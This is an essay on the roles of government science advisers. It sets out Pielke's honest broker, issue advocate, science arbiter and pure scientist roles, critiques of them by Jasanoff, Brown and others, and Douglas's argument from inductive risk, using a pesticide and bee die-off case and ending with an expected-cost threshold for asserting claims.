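# The roles of the science adviser: honest broker, issue advocate and others, applied to advice on AI risk

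## What science advisers do and why their role is disputed

A science adviser is anyone who gives a government expert evidence for a decision. This includes the official who briefs a prime minister, the professor who sits on a departmental committee, the scientist who writes an international report and the researcher who spends a morning answering questions in parliament. The philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Values in Science* how governments in the developed democracies steadily involved scientists more closely in their decisions over the twentieth century. Advisers and the people who study them still disagree about what an adviser should do.

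Most of the disagreement shows up in a single decision. Douglas's *Science, Values, and Democracy* (2021) uses the example of a bee die-off that a class of pesticides may have caused. Suppose a minister must decide this spring whether farmers may keep using the pesticides. The facts will not be in by then, because bees fly where they like, which makes controlled field studies extremely difficult, and people value bees too much to give up enough hives for a large experiment. An adviser could report findings, such as how the pesticides kill insects and that the deaths began a few weeks after spraying. Or the adviser could estimate the probability that the pesticides are a main cause, say 70 per cent. A more ambitious adviser might list options (a full ban, a ban while crops flower, a lower dose, another year of monitoring) with the likely effects of each. Some advisers would simply recommend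 that the minister suspend the pesticides now.

The political scientist Roger Pielke sorted advisers into four roles, based on differences such as whether they only report findings or also set out options. An adviser who only reports findings still has to choose which ones to report, and any list of options leaves some out. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that even a plain factual claim involves value judgements, because the adviser must decide how much evidence is enough to assert it.

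### Kinds of adviser

Britain has had a chief scientific adviser for the whole government since 1966, when the prime minister Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the post has no basis in statute, and its holder reports to the cabinet secretary and the prime minister. The prime minister also chooses the adviser. Rishi Sunak selected the mathematical biologist Angela McLean after an open competition, according to the UK government's *New Government Chief Scientific Adviser Appointed*. The chief adviser receives questions in conversation, sometimes daily. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks.

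Much of what is said in such meetings stays private, and Douglas thinks it has to, because an official who fears looking foolish will not voice the mistaken ideas the adviser is there to correct. This means the public cannot inspect the advice. Voters can only judge the politician who chose the adviser, so Douglas thinks the politician and adviser need to share at least some values.

A standing committee works more formally, with members who serve fixed terms and advise a department as needed. Under the UK government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021), a committee gives independent scientific advice and does not represent outside interests, even if a member was appointed for expertise in one of them. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* distinguishes councils that take a strategic view of a department's whole field from committees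 that scrutinise its data on one topic. It also describes a newer form, the college of experts, a roster of specialists whom officials can consult individually. Five central departments had one by mid-2026. These bodies are not always permanent. Britain's AI Council, set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023 as the responsible department moved to more ad hoc advice.

National academies, such as the US National Academy of Sciences or Britain's Royal Society, are outside government. When a government wants an authoritative answer to a particular question, an academy can assemble a panel from several disciplines. The panel reads the literature, argues and drafts a report. This takes months at least. Because the panel publishes its report, other experts can check its claims and the public can see who served on the panel.

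An international assessment adds a second stage, in which governments negotiate the wording. Arthur Petersen, who took part in such negotiations at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes the procedure in a commentary on Douglas's lecture. Scientists write the chapters, which governments may not alter. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors can veto any change.

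The invited witness has the least settled position. A parliamentary committee chooses the witness and asks questions aloud, and the witness answers on the spot. In April 2014, members of the House of Commons asked three people 67 questions for the Science and Technology Committee's *GO-Science Review of Science Advisory Councils 2013* (2014). All three were already advisers in another capacity, one as the government's chief scientific adviser and the others as chairs of standing bodies. One person can hold two of these positions and may have different duties in each.

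Science advice in emergencies takes a hybrid form. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) changes its membership with the crisis and has no time for a long report. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found, in a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), that SAGE recruited through existing networks and favoured people who could free up time from their normal jobs. It also found that ministers told SAGE little about their overall objectives when they commissioned advice, which made it harder for the scientists to put that advice in context. The Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends, among other things, a permanent register of experts willing to serve.

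### The linear model and the value-free ideal

Two ideas have long shaped how people usually see the work of science advisers. One is the linear model, the view that agreement on the facts must come before political agreement and can compel a policy. In the bee case, a minister who held this view would wait for the entomologists to agree, then treat a ban as following from their agreement.

During the pandemic, British decision-makers often repeated that they were "following the science", especially in the early days, as the BBC's health correspondent Nick Triggle recalled in November 2025. Taken literally, the phrase means that the science determines the decision. A written submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defending SAGE called the slogan unhelpful because SAGE gave advice, while it was up to elected politicians to balance competing considerations. McLean prefers to speak of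 "taking account of" the science, according to Rice University's *Why governments need science advice*. A minister could accept every finding about the pesticide and still refuse a ban because farm incomes matter more to her. Douglas considers such a refusal legitimate, so long as the politician argues openly for the trade-off and answers to voters for it.

The value-free ideal concerns an earlier stage. It holds that social and ethical values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. Its defenders accept that values can influence other parts of science, so a scientist may study bees out of love for them or refuse to do a cruel experiment. But when scientists assess the results, only criteria such as simplicity, scope and explanatory power may guide their judgment. An entomologist who wants a ban and a toxicologist who works for the manufacturer should therefore reach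 the same conclusion about what a field trial supports.

Douglas dates the ideal in its full form to an argument among philosophers in the 1950s. She gives three reasons for its appeal, which partly explain why it lasted. First, wanting a claim to be true adds nothing to the evidence for it. Second, scientists seemed to have good enough criteria of their own for drawing conclusions from evidence. Third, many people thought that science could have authority in public debate only if it stood apart from everyone's politics. Douglas sees some merit in the first reason and thinks the other two inadequate.

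The hope for a neutral authority also ties the ideal to the linear model. Facts could end a quarrel between farmers and beekeepers only if both sides accepted that nobody's politics had shaped them. This picture also promised scientists insulation from politics and gave politicians some cover. John Krebs, a former head of Britain's Food Standards Agency, complained in The Independent of a government that hid behind science when a decision was hard to accept and rejected it when the resulting policy might offend parts of the press. However, an adviser who says "taking account of" has given up the linear model but may still believe that the science itself was free of values.

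### "On tap, but not on top"

Advisers often sum up their position with the saying that experts should be on tap, but not on top. The Independent credits it to Winston Churchill, but Douglas traces it only as far back as the 1950s, when versions appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Douglas reads the saying as requiring governments to have access to expertise and to use it openly enough for the public to judge what they did with it, and requiring experts to leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. McLean says of her own job, "I cannot make them use that advice."

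There is some evidence that British advisers see themselves this way. *Politicians in white coats* (2018) surveyed 338 members of 46 scientific committees about their work. Of the scientists among them, 15 per cent agreed that their advice had to consider what was politically feasible, and 73 per cent disagreed. Members rarely reported that government steered them towards a conclusion it wanted. These are advisers' accounts of themselves, and a scientist has reason to remember being independent. A third of the scientists also said that their advice rested more often on their own judgement than on specific pieces of research, which fits less well with the idea that advisers simply supply facts.

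The saying also doesn't specify what kind of advice scientists should give. A contributor to Significance's *From science to advice* argues that a scientist should not even tell government which things work, and should only set out aspects of the available options. McLean seems to have gone further. People told her early in her tenure that Britain was doing too little to prepare for the effects of climate change, and she and her colleagues pushed the subject until the government adopted a national scenario for adaptation. She never took the decision, so in one sense she was not "on top". But she pressed a subject that a minister might have preferred to leave alone. The saying even allows an adviser to recommend a policy outright, provided that the minister remains free to ignore the recommendation.

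### What an adviser owes before and after speaking

Whatever advice they give, advisers also have evidential duties, which cover what they must look for, check, be sure of before asserting, disclose, and later correct. The bee case illustrates all five.

1. What to look for: how widely the adviser must search, including for evidence against the favoured explanation. Did anyone consider disease, or the weather?
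2. What to check oneself: which results the adviser must examine at first hand, and which the adviser may take on trust from colleagues or from the manufacturer.
3. How sure to be before asserting: how probable the claim must be before the adviser states it as a finding. This is the evidential threshold.
4. What to disclose: the uncertainties, the points where another expert might judge differently, and the values or interests that bear on the judgement.
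5. When to correct: what the adviser must do when new evidence arrives, or when somebody misreports the advice.

In practice these duties overlap, as Petersen's account of the IPCC shows. In Shanghai in January 2001 he sat in the group that negotiated the statement that human greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. "Likely" meant a 66 per cent chance. This puzzled Petersen, because anyone who believed the climate models would have put the figure well above 90 per cent. He went through internal emails and interviewed people, and found that the lead authors had lowered the figure because they did not trust the models enough. That judgement may well have been sound, but the report did not mention it, so no minister could have known about it. Petersen also thinks the panel reported statistical uncertainty carefully but gave too little attention to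 whether the models were any good.

Private individuals presumably also have a duty to base their beliefs on evidence, but it is lighter than an adviser's. A beekeeper who decides on thin evidence that pesticides killed his bees may waste some money on a new supplier.

One difficulty is that the listener usually cannot check what the adviser says. Douglas arranges experts along a spectrum. At one end are the car mechanic and the chess master, whose success anyone can see. At the other are the epidemiologist and the climate modeller, whose work involves scales and complications that a layperson cannot assess. Good advice from these experts may be followed by a bad outcome, and a lucky guess by a good one, so results are a poor test. A minister can instead ask advisers to explain what they think, why, and which of their judgements are doubtful, but often only another expert can tell whether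 the explanation is honest. Douglas imagines a panel that professes great concern for human health but relies on studies of animals known to be insensitive to the chemical in question, without the public noticing.

The other is that people will act on what the adviser says. Scientists expect others to believe them, Douglas argues, and that authority gives them a particular responsibility not to be reckless or negligent in their claims. In 2009 a run of small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila. A public official announced, with the supposed backing of an expert risk commission, that the tremors were reducing the danger of a major earthquake. The seismologists on the commission knew that in that region the opposite was true, Douglas writes, and none of them corrected him. Residents usually left their homes during such tremors and spent the night in the town square, but after the announcement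 many stayed inside. The earthquake killed about 300 people, and the case against the experts rested on some 30 deaths that resulted from this change. A court convicted them, and a higher court later cleared the scientists. Researchers abroad protested that Italy had put colleagues on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, but the trial judge had made it clear that nobody expected a prediction. People had expected an accurate assessment of the risk.

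## Pielke's four roles and the case for the honest broker

Roger Pielke wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007) for working scientists, after dealing with them daily for some fifteen years. In the book's second chapter, *The big picture, science, and democracy*, he acknowledges that the argument may be familiar to scholars who study science and society, but says most scientists had never come across it. He argues that scientists whose research bears on a political question take on one of four roles, knowingly or not, and do better to choose their role deliberately.

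### Two views of democracy, two views of science

Pielke derives the roles from two matters on which advisers disagree, often without noticing.

One is democracy. In the view he names after James Madison, the fourth US president, politics is a contest between interest groups, and a scientist can enter it like anyone else by lending knowledge to one of them. In the rival view, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, author of *The Semisovereign People* (1960), elites compete by offering alternatives, and the public and its representatives choose between them. Experts then have their own job of making the alternatives clear to those choosing.

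Advisers also differ in their view of science. Some hold the linear model, in which the facts come first and policy follows. Others hold what Pielke calls the stakeholder model. They think the people who will use knowledge should have some influence on how scientists produce it, and they do not expect science for policy to be free of values.

Each pairing of views gives a role.

| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
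|---|---|---|
| Madison: interest groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: the public chooses between alternatives | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The pure scientist accepts the linear model and Madison's contest, and so can publish the facts and leave interest groups to fight over what to do. Pielke doubts that this role exists, except for occasional lucky moments in graduate school, because research funders expect useful results. The science arbiter accepts the linear model and Schattschneider's democracy, and answers a decision-maker's factual questions but goes no further. In a University of Colorado podcast (2023), Pielke gave the expert committees behind vaccine approval as an example. The issue advocate rejects the linear model, joins the contest and tries to narrow the choice, often to one policy. The honest broker also rejects the linear model, but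 tries to clarify the options or add to them, and leaves the choice to somebody else.

*Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of Pielke's book, introduces the roles with the example of a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. A local who behaves like a pure scientist hands over the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, the US government's report on healthy eating. A science arbiter answers the visitor's questions, as a hotel concierge would. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker provides information about all the restaurants in town.

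The arbiter and the advocate in this story are slightly harder to tell apart than they look. When Pielke retold it in a talk that The Working Waterfront reported, the advocate sent him to McDonald's, and he wondered whether the man owned stock in the company or had a nephew working there. The arbiter suggested three or four places that serve lobster on the water, which also narrowed the choice. This is harmless if Pielke had asked for lobster on the water, but if the arbiter supplied that preference himself, he was acting as an advocate.

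*When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), an article by Pielke that contains much of the book's argument, illustrates the border between arbiter and broker with the IPCC's projection that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. An arbiter can explain where the estimates come from, how scientists define a global average and how confident they are. An adviser who discusses what the range means for a choice between, say, a carbon tax and higher sea walls is no longer an arbiter.

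### Tornado politics and abortion politics

The right role depends on the kind of decision. Pielke illustrates this with a thought experiment in another chapter, *Values*. About fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so they need to know when and where it will hit and how strong it will be. With that information, they will mostly agree on whether to go down to the basement. Then the same people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. Medical facts are relevant, but no amount of new ones would make the two sides agree.

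People also use information differently in the two cases. David Pannell reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*. Under a tornado warning, people use information to compare their options, and they want the analysis to be complete. In an argument about abortion, they use it to justify a position they already hold, so a selective analysis suits them better. Pielke does not think either kind of politics is better.

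Pure scientists and science arbiters are enough in tornado politics, where people agree on values and uncertainty is low. If either condition fails, Pielke thinks the scientist has to choose between narrowing the options as an issue advocate and widening them as an honest broker.

Uncertainty can matter even when everyone wants the same thing, as Pannell's version of the tornado story illustrates. The people in the building can shelter in its basement, which is fairly safe, or run to a proper tornado shelter, which is completely safe if they reach it but probably fatal if the tornado catches them outside. A good forecast makes the choice easy, but with a bad one, two people who both want to live could reasonably choose differently because one is readier to gamble. A scientist who tells them what to do has decided for them how much risk to take.

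An adviser also cannot count on research to restore tornado politics. In the chapter *Uncertainty*, Pielke defines uncertainty as a situation in which more than one outcome is consistent with what we expect. He points out that research on a complex system often increases uncertainty. Even when research reduces it, people may still disagree about policy.

The bee die-off from the previous section meets neither condition, because farmers and beekeepers want different things and nobody will know the cause by spring. On Pielke's test, the minister should hear from an honest broker or from issue advocates rather than a science arbiter.

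### How an arbiter becomes a stealth advocate

Suppose the arbiter goes anyway, and the minister asks whether the pesticides caused the deaths. The adviser says only that they probably did, with a likelihood of about 70 per cent. The beekeepers are already campaigning on the claim that pesticides kill bees, and the manufacturer on the claim that nobody has proved it. The beekeepers can now use the adviser's answer in their campaign.

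In *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, Pielke (2015) thinks that when an issue is already deeply political, the sides have tied themselves to scientific claims in advance. If a scientist then discusses the science without its political context, advocates will use whatever the scientist says. He recalls a lunch with two members of the US National Academy of Sciences who told him they wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject, not to take sides. He thought their wishes made no difference. He calls the result stealth advocacy, which means arguing for a policy while claiming only to report the science, and he credits the term to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

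In his 2006 article, Pielke gives another reason why sticking to the facts does not keep an adviser out of politics. Ministers want to know what a finding means for action. If scientists decline to tell them, they ask somebody who will, nearly always an interest group, so the arbiter's restraint gives lobbyists more influence.

He also thinks the linear model tempts scientists because it gives them a privileged place in the argument. His main example is the fight over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Many scientists attacked the book in the press, and some threatened its publisher with a boycott. Pielke says Lomborg and his critics both wrote as though whoever had the facts right had also won the political argument. But the two sides agreed on what to do about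 forests while disagreeing about the science, and they largely agreed about climate science while disagreeing about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. The book's sales quadrupled after *Scientific American* published an issue that was very critical of it.

Pielke's account deals poorly with scientists who expose bad scholarship, as the Lomborg case shows. Ken Rice (2021), in *Some reflections on (corona) truth wars*, notes that Lomborg's critics had good grounds, since a later analysis of the whole dispute concluded that his book was not a reliable source. Someone should be able to point this out, but Rice objects that under Pielke's scheme, a scientist who does so is a stealth advocate if she keeps quiet about her politics and an issue advocate if she doesn't. Either way, she appears to be politicising science, and the public is no closer to knowing whom to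 trust.

Pielke can reply that an adviser who corrects a false claim should also say which policies the correction affects. That is sound advice when she has time to follow it, but the claim is false whether or not anyone has worked through the policies.

Part of the trouble is that Pielke uses "stealth advocate" for two things. He describes the stealth advocate as someone who "seeks to hide" advocacy behind science, which is a kind of deceit, but he also says that the expert's intent does not matter. The adviser who said 70 per cent and meant it has deceived nobody. It would be fairer to say that her answer helps one side whatever she intends, and that she should know this before she gives it. Pielke himself insists that experts have a responsibility to understand the politics before they engage.

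Sometimes the adviser cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better role. In *Devaluing Science*, his review of the book in The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler uses the US Clean Air Act as an example. Once the EPA concludes that a pollutant threatens public health, the act requires it to regulate, even if the regulation is impractical or does little good. Scientists who answer that factual question in effect make the decision, so companies and campaigners fight over the finding. Adler complains that Pielke writes as if scientists' choices caused most of this. He has a point, because an arbiter in that position cannot help by setting out options that the law has already removed.

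### The case for the honest broker

Pielke has repeatedly contradicted the view, attributed to him in naturalsciences.ch's *Model 7*, a Swiss guide for researchers, that the honest broker is the only role that meets the needs of a functioning democracy. In 2015 he called issue advocacy "a noble calling" and listed causes of his own, including a carbon tax and the reform of FIFA, football's world governing body. In a later newsletter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he wrote that a good system of advice has plenty of people in all four roles. He tells his students that he doesn't care which they pick, though he recommends against stealth advocacy.

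Pielke believes that there are many advocates and few honest brokers. In his view, scientists become advocates by default because advocacy is attractive and interest groups welcome them, while few people work out what else a government might do. He also worries that advocacy damages science's standing with the public, a claim that surveys and experiments can test.

His best example is the ozone layer. In the 1980s some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying it, while others worked on substitutes. Once the substitutes proved affordable, industry became more willing to accept regulation. Pielke suggests that the debate might have lasted much longer if the scientists working on substitutes had spent their time on it instead.

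The social scientist Taylor Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, reads the same history differently. Some firms had already begun to phase out CFCs under public pressure, and Greenpeace, a partisan campaigning group, helped to widen the choice by hiring engineers to develop a refrigerator without them. Dotson borrows from the political scientist Charles Lindblom the idea of the "thoughtful partisan", an expert who admits to working for particular interests and looks for measures that opponents can live with. If he is right about CFCs, the example supports the search for new options more than it supports the honest broker.

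The honest broker's other attraction is that it separates supplying information from making the decision. Pielke's favourite comparison is the travel website Expedia, which shows flights from many airlines, while an airline's own site shows only that airline's flights. The traveller still chooses the flight and is responsible for the choice of destination.

Pielke doubts that one person can be an honest broker, because experts differ about what the science says, everybody has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything that matters to a policy. He therefore wants committees to do it, preferably official ones with good access to policymakers. One model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise the US Congress. Its reports set out a range of policies and showed how each related to disagreements over both science and policy, according to Mark Brown's *Review of Roger S. Pielke,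 Jr., The Honest Broker* (2008), as quoted in the Impact Analysis blog post *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009). Universities can try it too. John Callewaert's *Should researchers be honest brokers or advocates* describes how the University of Michigan used an honest-broker frame to analyse the options for fracking in the state.

There is little evidence that such bodies improve decisions. Two reviewers in the journal *Policy Sciences* complained that Pielke named the Office of Technology Assessment, Britain's Foresight programme and Europe's Enquete Commissions without showing what good any of them had done. Pielke quoted the complaint in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences* (2009) and called it well taken.

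He also accepts that some decisions do not need a broker. If advocacy groups together already cover the possible choices, the decision-maker can listen to them all. A broker helps most when the options are vague or missing and the politics could still shift, when the parties have reached gridlock, or when the subject requires unusual expertise. "Abortion politics" is an odd name for the conditions in which he wants brokers because, on his 2006 account, abortion itself does not need one. He argues that the options are clear, the sides have formed, and it may not matter much if scientists join them.

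In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith gives an example that extends this exception considerably. At a Washington conference in 2003 he asked two staff directors of a congressional committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they would turn to first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists knew the subject, answered quickly and presented both sides fairly, because a lobbyist who misled them would be ruined. This is only an anecdote, but it counts against the view that useful advice has to come from a disinterested source. Pielke could answer that advocates cover the options only where every interest can afford one. In a dispute over pesticides, for example, the manufacturer has a lobbyist and the beekeepers may have one, but wild bees are represented only if someone takes an interest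 in them.

### Issues that change kind

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, reviewed Pielke's book in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008). She shared his wish for more honest brokers but thought his framework too simple. She argued that the border between tornado politics and abortion politics is not fixed, because scientists keep moving it as they learn. People once treated racial discrimination as a matter of values, but biologists have since found that skin colour does not correlate with significant differences in ability, and that finding now constrains policy. Climate science has made high-carbon habits, once considered a private matter, look like misconduct. Technology can also move the border. For example, a way of reprogramming adult cells might end the dispute over embryonic stem cells.

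The racial example seems to me the weakest of these as a case of knowledge settling values, since most people who oppose discrimination would still oppose it if the biology had come out differently. The other examples are stronger, and Pielke can accept them. His test is about a decision at a particular time, so an issue can still move towards agreement later, as it did in his own ozone story because of an invention.

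An adviser still has to decide which kind of politics she is facing before she can choose a role, and people dispute that judgement. Pannell names climate change as an obvious case of scientists treating abortion politics as tornado politics. Jasanoff, in American Scientist (2008), names it as an issue that knowledge has moved from abortion politics towards tornado politics. Calling climate a tornado implies that opponents have no legitimate disagreement left, while comparing it to abortion implies that climatologists' findings will settle very little. Pielke's test cannot resolve this dispute, because it takes the classification as given.

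Jasanoff also denies that more options are always better. In 1984 a British commission chaired by Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos, under state regulation, only until the fourteenth day. People who disagreed deeply about embryos could accept this limit. If the commission had acted as an honest broker and offered a range of options, from a total ban to no limit, the argument might have gone on for years.

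Pielke could say that this was issue advocacy, which he considers legitimate when it is open. The commission recommended a policy without pretending that embryology required it. That answer works, but it weakens his warning that authoritative advisory bodies lose legitimacy when they act as advocates, because on Jasanoff's account this one served both science and the public by doing so. Perhaps a committee risks its legitimacy less by recommending a policy than by claiming that the science left no alternative.

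Jasanoff's other example is less persuasive. Pielke had criticised climate scientists for supporting the Kyoto Protocol so enthusiastically that they narrowed the debate. Jasanoff replies that a treaty keeps countries talking, so supporting Kyoto could mean supporting further discussion. It could, but that is a judgement about diplomacy, and Pielke asks only that a climatologist who makes it acknowledge that she is speaking as a citizen with a view on treaties.

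### Who writes the list

Mark Brown made the deepest objection in his review, which Rice quotes: "Every definition of policy options involves the exercise of power". He included the definitions that honest brokers offer.

In the bee case, every option on the adviser's list, from a full ban to another year of monitoring, concerns the chemical. None compensates beekeepers or pays farmers to grow something else, so a minister who reads the list will think she has a chemicals problem. The adviser may not have intended this, since a toxicologist thinks of toxicological remedies, and an agricultural economist would have written a different list. The order of the options can also influence the choice, and even Pielke's travel website has to list some flight first.

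Rice attributes a related complaint to the pseudonymous climate blogger Eli Rabett, that brokers in ordinary life mostly reduce choice. A visitor looking for dinner wants five good restaurants rather than details of four hundred, and somebody has to decide what "good" means. Pielke's definition leaves room for this, because a broker may clarify the choice without expanding it. However, clarifying often means cutting options, which requires a criterion.

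Pielke could reply that power comes in degrees. A minister who receives six options with their likely effects can do more than a minister who receives one recommendation, even if somebody else chose the six. He could also argue that ministers need advice soon, so an adviser who knows that all lists of options are partial still has to write one. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (2005), he and Daniel Sarewitz had told earlier critics that admitting the entanglement of facts and values "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

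I find the first reply convincing as a comparison between a broker and an advocate, but it does not show that a broker is neutral. In one respect the broker's power is harder to resist, because a reader can see what an advocate wants but may never notice what a broker has left off a list.

Pielke recommends committees because they should catch omissions that an individual would miss. A committee does this only if its members differ in the relevant way. Pielke described a US drug panel that voted to keep the painkillers Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx on the market. Ten of its 32 members had consulted for the drugs' makers. Nine of those ten voted to keep Bextra, and without the ten the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw it. He also complained that the National Research Council thought it improper to ask prospective panellists about their politics.

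Smith adds that the IPCC is already the broad committee Pielke recommends, yet Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy. Pielke has a good answer to this. The IPCC's mandate is to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, so in his view it does not assess alternatives, and its breadth does not help it act as an honest broker. To do that, a body would need both a varied membership and an instruction to set out options, and he concedes that few have had both.

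### Who awards the title

No one certifies honest brokers, so an adviser can claim the title and a rival can deny it without either having to give evidence. In 2009 the journalist John Tierney used Pielke's term as an accusation when he asked whether President Obama's science advisers could be honest brokers. The blogger at Impact Analysis objected that Pielke had not meant it that way, since he considers all four roles proper.

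Rabett (2010) asked who pays the broker, who asks for the brokering, and what behaviour the job rewards. Jasanoff raised the same worry more generally in a comment that appears in *The art and science of effective science advice* (2013), a post by the blogger Judith Curry. Jasanoff observed that advisers keep politicians honest and that somebody has to watch the advisers.

In *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker* (2005), a post about a blog run by climate scientists, Pielke asked how far scientists who claim to be honest brokers are responsible when advocates use their names. He also criticized officials who held two roles at once. Leon Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics while helping to draft a conservative agenda for legislation on cloning and stem cells, and Rajendra Pachauri chaired the IPCC while calling for support for the Kyoto Protocol. Pielke said that each was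 using a neutral office for political ends.

By his own account, though, Pielke too was an advocate while he was helping a committee. The difference is presumably the subject: a person can campaign about football and also assist an unrelated panel, whereas Kass and Pachauri campaigned on the matters their bodies advised on. That distinction is reasonable, but outsiders can apply it only if advisers publish what they campaign for. Pielke also says that "honest" refers to a commitment to clarify the choice, so a broker's sincerity doesn't matter. This helps, because outsiders can partly check such a commitment by asking whether the adviser published the options, explained the exclusions, and added an option when someone pointed out that it was missing. Pielke did not turn his definition into such a test, and without one a minister learns little from the title.

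### A broker of scientific alternatives

Jasanoff ends her review by arguing that expert advisers "would do best to function as honest brokers of scientific alternatives", rather than of the policy alternatives that Pielke's broker offers. She means that they should disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are.

Her reason is that she disagrees with Pielke about what is wrong with the linear model. Pielke objects to the step from facts to policy. Jasanoff accepts learning the facts before acting, and says that to this extent everybody believes in the linear model. She objects that scientists build values and social preferences into their methods and priorities, and then stop seeing them. A broker who treats the science as finished and attaches policies to it passes those values on to the minister unexamined.

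In the bee case her broker would begin with the 70 per cent. One entomologist might count only controlled trials, find few, and put the probability lower. Another might give weight to the timing of the deaths and put it higher. A third might think the surveys counted the wrong hives. The minister would hear which conclusions each approach supports, where the experts disagree, and what nobody knows. The 2001 IPCC report would have had to explain why it lowered its figure for human influence.

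This partly answers Brown's objection, because it exposes choices that Pielke's broker makes before writing the list. But somebody must still decide which scientific alternatives deserve consideration, and a manufacturer can always find a scientist who offers one. Adler notes that some stealth advocates exaggerate uncertainty, and her broker could give them material for this. As a safeguard, Jasanoff proposes that the forums in which experts deliberate should pass democratic tests of balance and fair representation, which raises again the question of who sits on the committee.

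Setting out only the readings of the evidence also has a practical drawback. The minister must decide about the pesticides by spring, and she could understand all three readings without knowing what her options are. Pielke's broker would give her those options. An adviser with enough time could do both kinds of brokering, setting out the policies and showing how the case for each changes with the reading of the evidence. An adviser with one page and an hour would have to leave most of this out.

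## Douglas's case that advisers must weigh the costs of error

An adviser who has explained how she reached her 70 per cent estimate, as Jasanoff would like, still has to decide what to tell the minister. She could say that pesticides are killing the bees, or that nobody has established this. Douglas argues that she must consider how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction when choosing between these statements, and that this value judgement is a proper part of the science.

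Douglas built on an older argument. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas applied the idea to research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), and developed it in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*.

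### The argument from inductive risk

The argument has four premises.

1. No amount of evidence proves a scientific claim.
2. A scientist who asserts a claim therefore risks saying something false, and one who declines to assert it risks withholding something true.
3. People believe scientists and act on what they say, so a scientist's mistake can harm them.
4. Scientists answer for the harm they could have foreseen, as other people do.

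A scientist deciding whether the evidence is sufficient has to consider the harm that each possible mistake would do, and comparing those harms requires values.

Rudner argued that because "no scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified", the scientist must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how much a mistake would matter ethically. Hempel was more guarded, insisting that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. But he pointed out that a scientist may accept or reject a hypothesis that is either true or false, and that nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without saying how good or bad each of these four outcomes is. He thought that if a hypothesis has no practical consequences, scientists could judge the outcomes by the aims of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

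Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists' own criteria, such as simplicity, are all they need. In *Science, Values, and Democracy* (2021), based on her 2016 lectures, Douglas answers that such criteria help a scientist judge how strong the evidence is, but not whether it is strong enough. She also considers three ways to decide whether it is strong enough without using ethics. A scientist could toss a coin, but would first have to decide when the evidence justified a toss. Scientists could consider only the consequences for other researchers, but it is hard to see why the consequences for everyone else should not count. Or they could always demand near-certainty, which amounts to deciding that false alarms are the only mistakes that matter.

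Another philosopher, Ernan McMullin, held that the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences. Douglas thinks this overlooks scientists' authority, since a scientist's claim starts to have effects as soon as others accept it. She also thinks that scientists take many of the risks of error early in their research, where ministers cannot see them.

The premise about responsibility is the easiest to resist, and in 2000 Douglas mostly took it for granted. Some professions are exempt. A defence lawyer may do her best for a client she suspects is guilty, and people don't blame her for the acquittal, because a prosecutor and a judge handle the other parts of the trial. Scientists could perhaps claim a similar exemption, but nobody plays the prosecutor's role for them. Douglas imagines that relieving scientists of the duty would require them to stop speaking in public, meet in secret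 and let other people decide which findings to release. She thinks this would be authoritarian and would probably make the science worse.

Douglas acknowledges that the argument has limits. A physicist who studies the coherence of atom beams can hardly hurt anyone by being wrong, so she need not consider ethics. Nor must a scientist who is almost certain, because the chance of error is too small to plan around. Where the science will probably be useful but nobody can foresee the harm from an error, Douglas leaves the question to case-by-case debate.

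### How sure is sure enough

Hempel treated a rule for accepting claims as a kind of decision rule, and gave maximising expected utility as an example. His example yields an exact threshold for how much evidence a claim needs, whereas Douglas describes the weighing of the costs of error in words.

Let p be the probability that a claim warning of a danger is true. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, meaning how much worse things go if the adviser asserts the claim when it is false than if she had said nothing. Let M be the harm from a missed danger, meaning how much worse things go if she says nothing when the claim is true than if she had warned people.

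- If she asserts the claim, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If she does not assert it, she is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.

Asserting is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

**Assert the claim when p > F / (F + M).**

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the adviser has to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but she doesn't have to put a price on a hive or a harvest.

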